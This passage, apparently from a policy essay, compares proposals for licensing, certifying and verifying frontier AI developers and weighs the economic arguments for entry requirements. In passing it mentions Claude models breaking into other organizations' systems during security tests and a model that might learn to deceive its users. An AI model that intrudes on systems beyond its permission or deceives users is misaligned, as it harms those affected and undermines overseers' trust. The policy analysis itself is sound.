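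He also points out that companies can capture any regulator, and that technology companies already lobby heavily out of public view. That is true, but it doesn't show the new organization would resist them better than an agency would. Under his plan, developers would hold almost half the board seats and could block independent candidates, and they have no such formal powers over an agency.

Another fear is that established companies would use the rules to keep newcomers out. Thomas replies that the computing for a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would make little difference. That argument holds for rules whose main burden is money, but a rule that required two years of incident records before a release would cost little and still exclude every new company. The agency would have to spot the problem when it reviewed the rule, perhaps because a start-up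 complained during public comment.

Thomas expects members to want strict enforcement against their rivals, because each rule burdens some companies more than others. But members might also go easy on one another, so he gives the agency its own power to enforce the rules and to punish the organization for neglecting them.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposed a voluntary scheme that gives developers a legal reason to join. If a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud thousands of pensioners, the victims may try to sue the developer, which has much more money than the criminal. Ball compares this with telephone fraud, where the victims can't sue the phone company. He worries that judges and juries with no knowledge of AI would otherwise write the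 first safety standards, based on the facts of whichever cases came up first.

A government commission would license private bodies with technical and legal expertise and independence from the industry. Each body would publish its own standards for safety and security. A developer could choose a body, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm caused by a customer's misuse of its models. The commission would audit the private bodies periodically and could withdraw their licenses.

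The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behavior by the developer, claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws, or harm that a model causes while the developer itself is using it. No customer was using the Claude models that broke into other organizations' systems during security tests, so a certificate would not have shielded Anthropic from lawsuits over those incidents.

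Ball would let legislators weaken certified developers' protection from lawsuits. They could limit it to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage, or have courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. He expects that some companies would then decline to join. The scheme depends on developers' fear of lawsuits, so a company that expected to win in court anyway would have little reason to accept an audit.

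Several private bodies would compete on price and methods. One might specialize in models that anyone can download, and another might use its own AI agents to monitor developers. The risk is that developers would choose the most lenient body. Ball's main safeguard is that if the commission disqualifies a body, all of its clients lose their protection. Ball also wants to allow specialized bodies, but Thomas objects that the safeguard would do little in one with only a few clients.

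Ball acknowledges that independence from the industry would also be difficult. Many qualified people will have worked for a frontier developer, and some will own its shares. He suggests requiring them to sell the shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and limiting by law the proportion of staff who recently worked in the industry.

California's SB 813 proposed a similar system. In the April 2026 version of the bill, a state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations", which could give legal benefits to the developers they verified. Thomas criticized the bill for making participation voluntary, since a developer that stayed out could still undercut the others on safety. He also objected that developers had no direct part in setting the standards, even though they know the most about the technology. Others would consider their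 exclusion an advantage.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed plan for private verifiers is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. The bill makes verification compulsory for the largest developers. It divides companies into three tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

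| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; file a disclosure statement |
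| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

All three tiers apply only to companies that train models above the bill's computing threshold. The financial tests are recalculated every month over a rolling period, so they could cover a fast-growing company in the middle of a year, which the state laws can't. But a company must meet both tests to move up a tier, so a start-up that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would remain in the lowest one. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would make it hard to respond if developers learned to build dangerous models cheaply.

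The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, which could be weak, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the developer's precautions are good enough. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, so on a simple calculation it would pass if its benefits were worth more than that. But verifiers might disagree about the probability, and nobody has a reliable way to settle which estimate is right. If another verifier put the chance at one in a hundred, the expected cost would rise to $10 billion, which could reverse the verdict.

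### Licensing the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act licenses the assessors of AI developers, not the developers themselves. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement much like the ones in New York and Illinois, and officials couldn't reject it for poor safety. A developer that failed to file would pay $10,000 a day, ten times the penalty in those states.

Verifiers would face a much harder test. They would apply to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with a plan that sets out their testing methods, their staff's qualifications and how they will keep up with new technology. To grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. A verifier would lose its license if its methods became obsolete or if it departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.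 It would also lose it if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

That last condition gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but it also requires the Under Secretary to know when a verified model is too dangerous. Thomas made this point about an earlier proposal for licensed auditors, arguing that their supervisor has to develop and run its own tests to find out whether their results are valid. Two sets of experts then end up doing the same work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government needs fewer experts, but it still needs some.

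A verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress a bad report. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it was responding. Within another seven days, the verifier would give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

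A bad opinion from the verifier wouldn't stop the developer from selling the model. The FRONTIER Act sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for developers that fail to hire a verifier, give it access or file the required reports. It sets no specific penalty for ignoring the verifier's advice, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Fathom, which otherwise praised the bill, asked for stronger government powers so that officials could make a company fix a weakness before a catastrophe was imminent.

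When a catastrophe looks imminent, the bill gives the verifier 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can suspend the model's training, release or internal use for up to 45 days with a provisional order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately breaks an order risks ten years in prison. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. The bill would therefore limit the kind of improvised action the government took against Fable 5.

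Ball's scheme protects developers from lawsuits, whereas the FRONTIER Act protects verifiers. If a model that a verifier has assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the verifier only for death or serious injury due to willful misconduct, and they need clear and convincing evidence. This protection may persuade more organizations to apply for licenses, since few could survive a lawsuit over a disaster. But it also leaves the risk of losing its license as a verifier's main legal reason to work carefully.

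### Trahan's revision

The July bill would have prevented states from placing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. The ban covered any requirement concerning catastrophic risk that made developers get certification, accreditation or other approval before training or releasing a model. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

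Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on November 19. It would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding weaker state laws and keeping more protective ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that she had not yet published the revised text. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In September, he hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the bill could join a larger package for a vote in December.

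How far the bill would override state law has affected its support. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, backed it after the sponsors narrowed an earlier draft to catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), titled its statement on the July version *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

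### Who pays, who chooses and what a refusal means

The three designs give developers different ways to influence their assessors.

| | Thomas's single organization | Ball's competing certifiers | The FRONTIER Act's verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes, if they have a large enough model | No | Only very large ones |
| Who pays? | Buyers of computing power, through a levy | Presumably the developer, since certifiers compete on cost | The developer hires the verifier |
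| Who chooses the assessor? | The law, since there is only one | The developer | The developer, among license holders |
| Can a developer look for a lenient one? | No | Yes, at the risk of losing its protection | Yes, but officials can order another assessment |
| What does a refusal mean? | The developer can't release the model | The developer can sell it without legal protection | Officials and the public learn of the problem; only an emergency order stops the model |

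When a single organization does all the assessments, a dissatisfied developer cannot choose another assessor and has to persuade the organization's board or appeal. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can hire another verifier. The July text does not forbid switching after a bad report, although the Under Secretary will already have received the report.

The small number of clients makes this worse. Perhaps five companies would count as very large developers. If three verifiers shared them, each would have one or two clients, and losing one could cost a verifier half its income or more. The bill forbids developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the result, but it leaves conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether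 they can meet demand and how independent they are.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks outside testers can't replace government reviews because they lack capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or at most 60, to examine a powerful model before release. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

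His objection applies more to several small verifiers than to Thomas's organization, which would have a large budget and permanent staff who could obtain clearances. Under the FRONTIER Act, a shortage of verifiers could also delay the scheme. The largest developers do not have to hire a verifier until the Under Secretary has licensed at least one with room for a client, so the duty never begins if no applicant qualifies. Once it does begin, they have up to a year to hire one.

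## The case against controlling entry, and where the views part

If a scheme can keep a model off the market, the model's developer has to wait for approval. Google can afford the delay, but a challenger might run out of money before the decision comes, which is one reason opponents expect licensing to protect today's leading companies. They also expect it to concentrate control of a general-purpose technology, threaten models that anyone can download, and require officials to apply standards that scientists can't yet write.

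Much of this case dates from 2023. Altman asked the Senate for licensing in May, and on June 10 the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) rejected the idea in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. On July 10 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard answered Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). The fullest academic version is *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), which was published in its final form in December 2024, after a brief on the research in November 2023. Howard hasn't changed his mind. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes him in June 2026 as wanting even self-improving AI opened up to as many people as possible.

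### The companies already in front

Guha and colleagues draw on older licensing regimes, citing a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, a sum few small companies can raise. That figure covers all the research behind the drug, so it overstates the cost of approval alone. They also cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health care occupations. License holders gain from keeping others out and have more reason to lobby than the patients who pay slightly more as a result.

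Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay AI as Normal Technology treats AI companies' lobbying for licenses as an attempt at regulatory capture. If licensing let only a few companies work on the most capable models, those companies could dismiss any critic as an outsider who didn't understand the models.

Supporters reply, much as Thomas did, that the rules would apply only to companies that can afford them. A high threshold does protect small companies, but a company loses the exemption just as it begins to threaten the leaders, when delaying it would help the leaders most. In other fields, the evidence on whether licensing reduces competition is mixed.

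Lawmakers could exempt challengers for longer, but this would delay oversight of those that become important. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required licenses only for dominant platforms, identified by sales and monthly users. Guha and colleagues observe that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. A rule like this would not have applied to OpenAI until after the launch that made it important.

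The newer worry is about the assessors. In September 2026 the conservative newsletter Amuse on X compared the FRONTIER Act to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, each appointment takes nine months, and an engineer never learns why his design failed. It worried about a laboratory of 12 engineers, but acknowledged that the bill requires a verifier only for the very largest developers. It proposed published waiting times, written reasons for a rejection, and a right to take valid test results from one verifier to another. Congress could add all three and still keep verification.

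### Who has access to the full model

Howard thinks licensing could make AI more dangerous. He argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool, any more than a computer maker can guarantee that no customer will email a blackmail threat. The only sure way to prevent misuse is to give the public a narrow service, such as a chat window with filters, instead of the model itself. The developer's own staff still have the full model and can retrain it, study its internal workings and remove its restrictions.

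If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, those employees will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government that regulates them. Rivals and criminals will try to steal the weights or bribe someone who has them. Ambitious people will seek jobs at the licensed companies or on the licensing board, which Howard thinks could become the most powerful group in the world. Better models also help their owners build the next ones, so the gap would widen.

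Narayanan and Kapoor add less dramatic risks of relying on a few models. A security flaw in one model would affect every application that uses it. If all the employers in a town screened résumés with the same model, an applicant it rated poorly would be rejected everywhere, whereas separate models might rate the applicant differently. A handful of companies would also decide what chatbots may discuss with millions of people.

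Supporters can answer that the cost of training is already concentrating power. In 2023 Howard put the price of a frontier model at about $100 million, which thousands of companies and most governments could have paid, but far fewer can pay billions. A license would at least let officials set conditions on how developers use their most capable models internally, which an unregulated leader does not face. But officials would have to enforce those conditions, and a licensing board close to the industry might protect the leaders without restraining them.

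Howard's argument also relies on a sharp distinction between developing a model and using it. He reasons that development can't be harmful because a model can't hurt anybody until someone uses it. The Claude incidents happened during testing, so this distinction offers little reassurance. Howard could count testing as use and regulate it that way, but a rule on risky testing would bind developers before release, which is much of what a development license is for.

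### Whether a license would stop anyone

Criminals won't apply for a license, so regulators would have to catch them training models without one. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to become harder every year as training got cheaper. They pointed to Falcon, one of the most capable downloadable language models of 2023, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train, or roughly $800,000 at the lowest rental price they quoted. The cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If the cost of training language models fell at the same rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. Watching everyone with that much money would take extraordinary surveillance, so they thought licensing could delay criminals by a few years at most.

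Howard doubted that governments could control computing at all, since people can link their home computers over the internet, and in 2023 gamers owned more computing power than AI companies did. That comparison is much weaker now, because Anthropic alone has reportedly committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing since then. A licensing authority could find the data centers that such money buys, and Smith's plan would license them directly.

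Koonin argues in a Hoover Institution paper that no government can decide alone which AI capabilities will exist, because researchers publish their methods and companies sell computing power around the world. He considers it feasible for a country to regulate how people use AI within its borders, but not to regulate the development of more capable systems. A national license would still cover the American companies that lead the field, and a government can refuse foreign developers access to its market, but neither measure could stop a foreign laboratory from training a dangerous model for its own purposes.

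Two objections to licensing, that it can't be enforced and that it would leave AI to a few giant companies, are hard to reconcile, because those companies wouldn't have a monopoly if anyone could train a frontier model in secret. Both could still prove right if honest start-ups obeyed the law and criminals ignored it. Supporters accept that some people would evade licensing, but think a few years' delay would be worthwhile if governments used the time to strengthen their defenses.

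### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot watch for misuse or cut off a user, as it could if it only sold access. A license that required monitoring after release, as *Certified Safe* proposes, would therefore be hard for the developer of an open model to satisfy, even if the model was no more capable than a closed one.

Howard returned to this in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), which uses "release" to mean publishing a model's weights and "deployment" to mean offering the model through a product or service. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly deploy. A law that restricted only release would have little effect on them and would remove competitors that give their models away.

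He also thinks open models would make people safer. Most websites run on software that anyone can inspect, and thousands of volunteers find and repair its flaws. Howard would like the world's experts on cyberattacks and pathogens to study AI in the same way, with full access to the best models. Guha and colleagues agree that openness helps outsiders find problems, but note that it also helps people with bad intentions or too little training.

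The comparison with software is weakest when the danger is deliberate misuse. When volunteers fix a flaw in a web server, its owners install the repair because they want to be safe, but someone who has downloaded a model to plan an attack will keep the unrepaired copy. Supporters of licensing point to the LLaMA leak, which nobody could undo. Their case is strong for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't justify restricting the far larger number of open models that couldn't.

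American developers might also claim a constitutional right to publish. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, but that this wouldn't rule out regulation. A licensing law would have to survive such a challenge, which would be more likely if the law made publication itself the offense.

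### Tests that nobody has yet

Crash tests work because engineers know how people use cars and what real collisions look like. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what its customers will do with it. One may use it to draft contracts and another to write malicious software. Guha and colleagues ask how a regulator could set a pass mark for a product without a particular purpose. In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argued that safety isn't something a model has by itself (Berkman Klein Center, *AI safety is not a model property*, 2024).

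Drug regulators have some experience with AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use it by August 2024. Each device has a known medical use, yet even these are hard to regulate when they change. The agency has begun to approve some future updates in advance, but not updates that would extend a device to a different group of patients. A chatbot's developer may change its model every few weeks. Requiring a new license for each update would overwhelm the licensing office, but if no update needed one, a developer could get a cautious model approved and later make it dangerous.

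*Certified Safe* drew on Carpenter's work, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, warn that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier AI. The regulated product is hard to define, and some of the risks are so unfamiliar that nobody can sensibly estimate their probability.

A license might also target the wrong danger. In 2023 an MIT class asked students without scientific training to test whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested pathogens and ways to obtain them. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and suppliers might do more good. Their comparison shows that a useful test must measure what a model provides beyond what is already public. But it is weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are far more capable than those the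 students used.

Supporters of early regulation reply that it can begin before standards exist. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, would start with broad principles, such as a duty to keep frontier systems safe and secure, and have regulators and outside experts closely watch how each developer carries them out. Governments would meanwhile hire specialists and write more detailed rules as they learned. Schuett and colleagues list the plan's assumptions, including that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator will accept.

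The second assumption looks doubtful if a broad principle decides whether a company may release a model. Commenting on the government's delays to releases in June 2026, Dean Ball said that developers recoup a significant share of their training costs in the few months after release, before rivals catch up (quoted in Willison 2026). A developer that had to guess what "safe and secure" meant could lose much of that period to a disagreement with an official. The same principle would do less damage in a yearly inspection, because the company could keep selling its model during the dispute.

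### Supervision without a license

Few of these critics want AI companies left entirely unregulated. Guha and colleagues' Stanford HAI brief, *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), favors reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor called for mandatory transparency reports two weeks after their essay on licensing, a position close to AEI's. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objects mainly to relying on licensing alone, especially if it covers only the most capable models.

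Howard wants to regulate risky applications, such as AI in medicine, and to require companies to disclose when they connect AI systems to sensitive infrastructure. If a machine that prints DNA could produce a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the machine. He would hold the person who misuses a general tool responsible, rather than its maker. He argued in 2024 that liability for makers would leave such tools to big businesses with large legal teams (quoted in Willison, 2024). He therefore disagrees with people who see lawsuits against developers as the main alternative to licensing.

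Rules on use can be burdensome too. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan examine a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required businesses to prepare a risk plan and an impact assessment if their AI systems affected access to jobs, loans and other services. A shop that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules on use would also do little to help if a model learned during training to deceive its users.

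In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would instead place duties on large developers as companies. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A threshold based on training would have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The sample rule would cover OpenAI regardless of which models it built.

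Supervising the company would also address dangers that don't come from any single model. A spy on the staff might sabotage the company's security systems, or a thief might copy a training method and use it to build new models abroad. Two models that are harmless separately might be dangerous together, for example if one could provide detailed information about pathogens and the other could carry out long tasks. Officials would no longer have to decide when a revised model counts as new, because the company would report regularly on everything it was training, storing or selling.

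A developer could try to stay under the spending threshold by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already look behind such arrangements in other industries, and that with only five to ten American companies at the frontier, the split would be obvious. They have no good answer for a cheap but dangerous model from a company below the threshold. They suggest investing heavily in protecting vital infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

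A company's spending would trigger the duties, so the company would not need permission to start. But Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the duties should be. They mention disclosure at one extreme and operating licenses like those of nuclear plants at the other, without endorsing either. A legislator could therefore adopt their definition of a covered company and still require such companies to hold a license.

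ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, is more detailed. Its proposal would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework, as the state laws already require, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for its contents. The framework would have to address weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The regulator could raise the required level of safety at each review but never lower it.

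Government examiners would check both whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework met the federal standards. Private verifiers could later take over much of the first task, but never the second. To stop developers from seeking out lenient verifiers, ARI would eventually have each developer choose one and the government assign another. Fees would pass through a public fund, and no verifier could earn more than a fixed share of its revenue from one client. Under a 25% cap, for instance, each verifier would need at least four clients, which would be difficult to arrange if the verifiers had only five developers to share.

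Developers would also report every quarter on how much of their own research AI had automated, and would report any major change within four business days. Compliance wouldn't protect them from lawsuits. States could pass stricter laws, and the system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

ARI doesn't describe a license for the company or routine approval for each model, but it would let senior officials halt training, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI also wants development or deployment to stop when the parties dispute whether a safeguard is adequate. The developer would then be in much the same position as an applicant waiting for model approval, but a new company could start work without first persuading anyone that it was fit to.

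### Four disagreements

ARI's proposal gives officials many of the powers that supporters of licensing want, without controlling who enters the industry. Whether control over entry is worth adding depends on four disagreements.

1. Do entry requirements improve safety? Supporters think that an examination of security, staff and finances would keep out careless developers. Critics think it would mostly keep out poor ones.

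2. Can a licensor judge fairly? Schuett and colleagues trust regulators to assess a company's practices before detailed tests exist. Howard expects powerful companies to gain control of the licensing board, and an honest board could still make arbitrary decisions if it lacked good tests.

3. When does one firm's failure harm the others? Customers might lose trust in every licensed developer, or they might simply move to a rival, which would then gain from the failure.

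4. Does shared harm make firms more careful? Developers that suffer for one another's mistakes have a reason to police the group. They also have a reason to hide those mistakes, and each may hope that the others will pay for the good name they all enjoy.

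## Whether entry requirements make developers safer

An entry requirement can make an industry safer by keeping careless firms out, or by pushing applicants to improve until they qualify. Economists have studied both effects for half a century, mostly among electricians, dentists and other individual workers. Most of their models deal with harm to buyers from poor service, whereas the worst AI accidents would hurt people who aren't the developer's customers.

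### When buyers can't tell good from bad

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed how buyers' ignorance can drive good sellers out of a market. In an invented example, three electricians do work that is worth $100, $200 and $300 to a customer and costs them $80, $160 and $240 to do. Customers can't tell them apart, so they offer each one the average value, $200. The best electrician would lose money at that price and leaves. The remaining work is worth $150 on average, which is less than the second electrician's $160 cost, so the second leaves too and customers can hire only the worst.

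A rule that barred the worst electrician would fix this market. The other two do work worth $250 on average, enough to cover either one's costs. The total gain, the value of the work minus its cost, would rise from $20 to $100. But if the best electrician's costs were $190, all three would keep working without any rule. Barring the worst would then reduce the total gain from $170 to $150, and customers might pay $250 instead of $200.

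Hayne Leland built a general model of such markets in 1979. The blog Healthcare Economist works through a version in which sellers' quality, q, ranges evenly from 0 to 1. A seller of quality q could earn R(q) elsewhere, and better sellers could earn more. Sellers enter until the price equals what the best of them could earn elsewhere. If that best seller has quality q\*, the supply is q\* and the average quality is q\*/2. Buyers' willingness to pay, p, depends on both, so the market settles where

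R(q\*) = p(q\*/2, q\*)

Too few good sellers enter, because each one raises average quality but receives only the going price. If the best seller in the market has quality q\*, a minimum standard L removes every seller below L and leaves a supply of q\* − L with an average quality of (q\* + L)/2. When q\* is 0.6, a standard of 0.2 cuts supply from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises average quality from 0.3 to 0.4. If the price rises as a result, sellers better than 0.6 may join. As the standard rises, the harm from lost supply eventually exceeds the benefit from better quality.

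A standard is more useful when buyers care a lot about quality and keep buying as the price rises, and when better quality costs little to provide. Frontier AI meets these conditions only partly. Buyers care about whether a model writes good code, but less about precautions that protect strangers. Some could switch to a free downloadable model if prices rose. Safety tests that delay a release are expensive.

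Leland's result also depends on his assumption about costs. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, assumed that sellers' opportunity costs fall with quality instead of rising. In that case the market doesn't generally supply too little quality, and licensing isn't always desirable. This could apply to AI if the most skilled developers also find safety work the cheapest.

Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Thomas, by contrast, worries that a self-regulatory organization for AI would do only the minimum the law demands. Both could be right about different rules. Established developers gain from a difficult entry examination they have already passed, but they must pay for strict tests of every new model. A supervising agency should therefore be suspicious when members propose tough conditions for newcomers and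 lenient ones for themselves.

### Licensing compared with certification

In Leland's model, sellers are good or bad from the start. Carl Shapiro's *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (1986) studies professionals who can invest in training, and treats a license as a requirement to invest a minimum amount. Training reduces the temptation to do shoddy work. For instance, an AI company that has already hired a team to test for biological risks saves little by skipping the test on its next model.

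Both licensing and certification tend to help customers who value quality highly, at the expense of those who don't. A bank might pay more for a model from a developer with strong security, while a student who wants help with an essay would prefer a cheaper one. Licensing can still raise the total gain if customers can't observe how much training a professional has. If they can observe it, licensing makes some people worse off and nobody better off, because customers who wanted a highly trained professional could already find one.

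Certification lets customers see how much training a professional has. Shapiro found that professionals may then train more than is useful in order to stand out, and that the result can be worse than either licensing or no rule at all. AI developers could similarly spend heavily on the tests that earn the best certificate, even if other precautions would prevent more accidents.

*Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions* makes a stronger case against both policies. Co-author Jonathan Berk explained the argument to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018). When some financial advisers are charlatans, the price of advice falls to reflect the risk. Forcing the charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices, which leaves clients worse off on balance. Even telling clients which advisers are good hurts the clients, because prices adjust. According to the paper, however, disclosure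 raises overall welfare, with the gains going to the skilled sellers, while a minimum standard lowers overall welfare.

### Harm to people who bought nothing

Berk's discount compensates only the buyer. A hospital that buys a cheap model pays less in return for the risk that the model works badly, but people who lose electricity because a stranger used the same model to attack the grid get no compensation.

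Certification has a similar limit, because even a fully informed customer may buy from a careless developer if its model is cheaper and the damage would fall on others. A license binds the developer whatever its customers want. Ball's certificates avoid the problem by attracting developers with protection from lawsuits, so they don't depend on customers' concern for strangers.

The economics blog Overcoming Bias doubts that harm to outsiders justifies much product regulation, because most products that governments restrict do little harm to anyone but the user, and the law already has ways to discourage the rest, which legislators could strengthen. This argument is reasonable for products such as ineffective medicines, but, as Sachs pointed out, it fails for an accident so large that the developer couldn't pay for the damage.

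Suppose a developer's owners can lose at most $100 billion, and an accident would do $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that lowers the yearly chance of that accident by one percentage point prevents $10 billion of damage a year on average, but saves the owners only $1 billion. If the precaution costs $3 billion a year, they have no financial reason to buy it, although it would prevent more than three times that much damage. A larger fine wouldn't change their decision, because the company couldn't pay it, but a licensing condition that applied before the accident could.

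The economic case for licensing AI developers rests mainly on preventing accidents. To do that, a licensor would have to identify the applicants likely to cause accidents, or make applicants take precautions that work.

### Ten applicants and an imperfect examination

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten companies apply for a license. Seven are careful, and each has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. The other three are careless, with a 5% chance each. If all ten operate, the expected number of accidents is 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.22 a year, or one about every four and a half years.

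A strong examination rejects 80% of careless applicants and 10% of careful ones. A weak one also rejects 10% of careful applicants, but only 30% of careless ones. The figures for admitted companies are averages, so they include fractions.

| | Careful companies admitted | Careless companies admitted | Expected accidents a year | Average yearly risk per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examination | 7 | 3 | 0.22 | 2.2% |
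| Strong examination | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.093 | 1.3% |
| Weak examination | 6.3 | 2.1 | 0.168 | 2.0% |

The strong examination prevents more than half of the accidents and the weak one about a quarter. But part of each improvement comes from having fewer companies. The average company that passes the weak examination is barely safer than the average applicant. If the companies that passed took over the customers of those that failed, and their risk grew in proportion to their business, the expected number of accidents would be about 0.20 with the weak examination and 0.135 with the strong one.

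Rejected companies might also keep operating. Under the strong examination, they account for 0.127 of the original 0.22 accidents a year. If all of them moved abroad and worked as before, the world would be no safer, although the licensing country might avoid some local accidents. Working in secret could make them more dangerous, because they would have trouble hiring security specialists or asking the authorities for help. If secrecy doubled each company's risk, the strong examination would cause more accidents than it prevented once more than half of the rejected companies kept operating in secret. Moving abroad is more realistic than working in secret, because a frontier developer's data centers are hard to hide.

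A license might make the companies that receive one less careful, because they face fewer competitors and customers may trust the license instead of asking questions. Econlib, a free-market website, argues that licensing agencies usually pursue unlicensed practitioners more eagerly than they discipline license holders, partly because professionals dislike reporting their colleagues. In the example, the weak examination's benefit would disappear if the risk at every licensed company rose by a third, while the strong examination would still do some good if that risk doubled.

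A company can also let quality slip after years of good work. Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality Products?*, model firms that have earned a good reputation and then face a sudden rise in costs. Some secretly cut quality while still charging for high quality. A minimum standard limits how far they can cut and may discourage some from cheating at all. An AI company facing a very large computing bill could be in the same position. An examination at entry wouldn't detect the change, so the licensor would need to keep inspecting.

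Applicants might, however, become safer in order to pass. If the examination led all three careless companies to reduce their risk to 2%, every applicant could pass and the expected number of accidents would be 0.13. That is lower than the weak examination achieves by turning companies away, and the public would keep all ten suppliers. The examination would have to reward real precautions, since a company could also learn to write a better application without becoming safer.

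### A license that saved lives

Some of the best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from midwifery. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studied the period from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states and at least a dozen municipalities began to require licenses for midwives. It used differences in the timing of these laws to estimate their effect on mothers' deaths, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes.

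Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. About 700 American women died for every 100,000 live births early in the century, so this was roughly 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 births. Anderson and colleagues also tested whether general improvements in hygiene that coincided with the laws explained the result, and found no sign that they did. If hygiene were the explanation, deaths from sepsis and tetanus unrelated to childbirth should have fallen in the same places.

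The study is relevant to AI for two reasons. It measures the effect of a first license, because midwives had been almost completely unregulated, whereas most research measures changes to existing rules. It also counts deaths instead of customer satisfaction. The licensing laws saved lives even though self-interested competitors helped bring them about. Doctors campaigned against midwives and blamed them for fatal infections, although studies at the time found higher death rates among mothers whom doctors attended than among those with trained midwives. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery, while others called for licensing.

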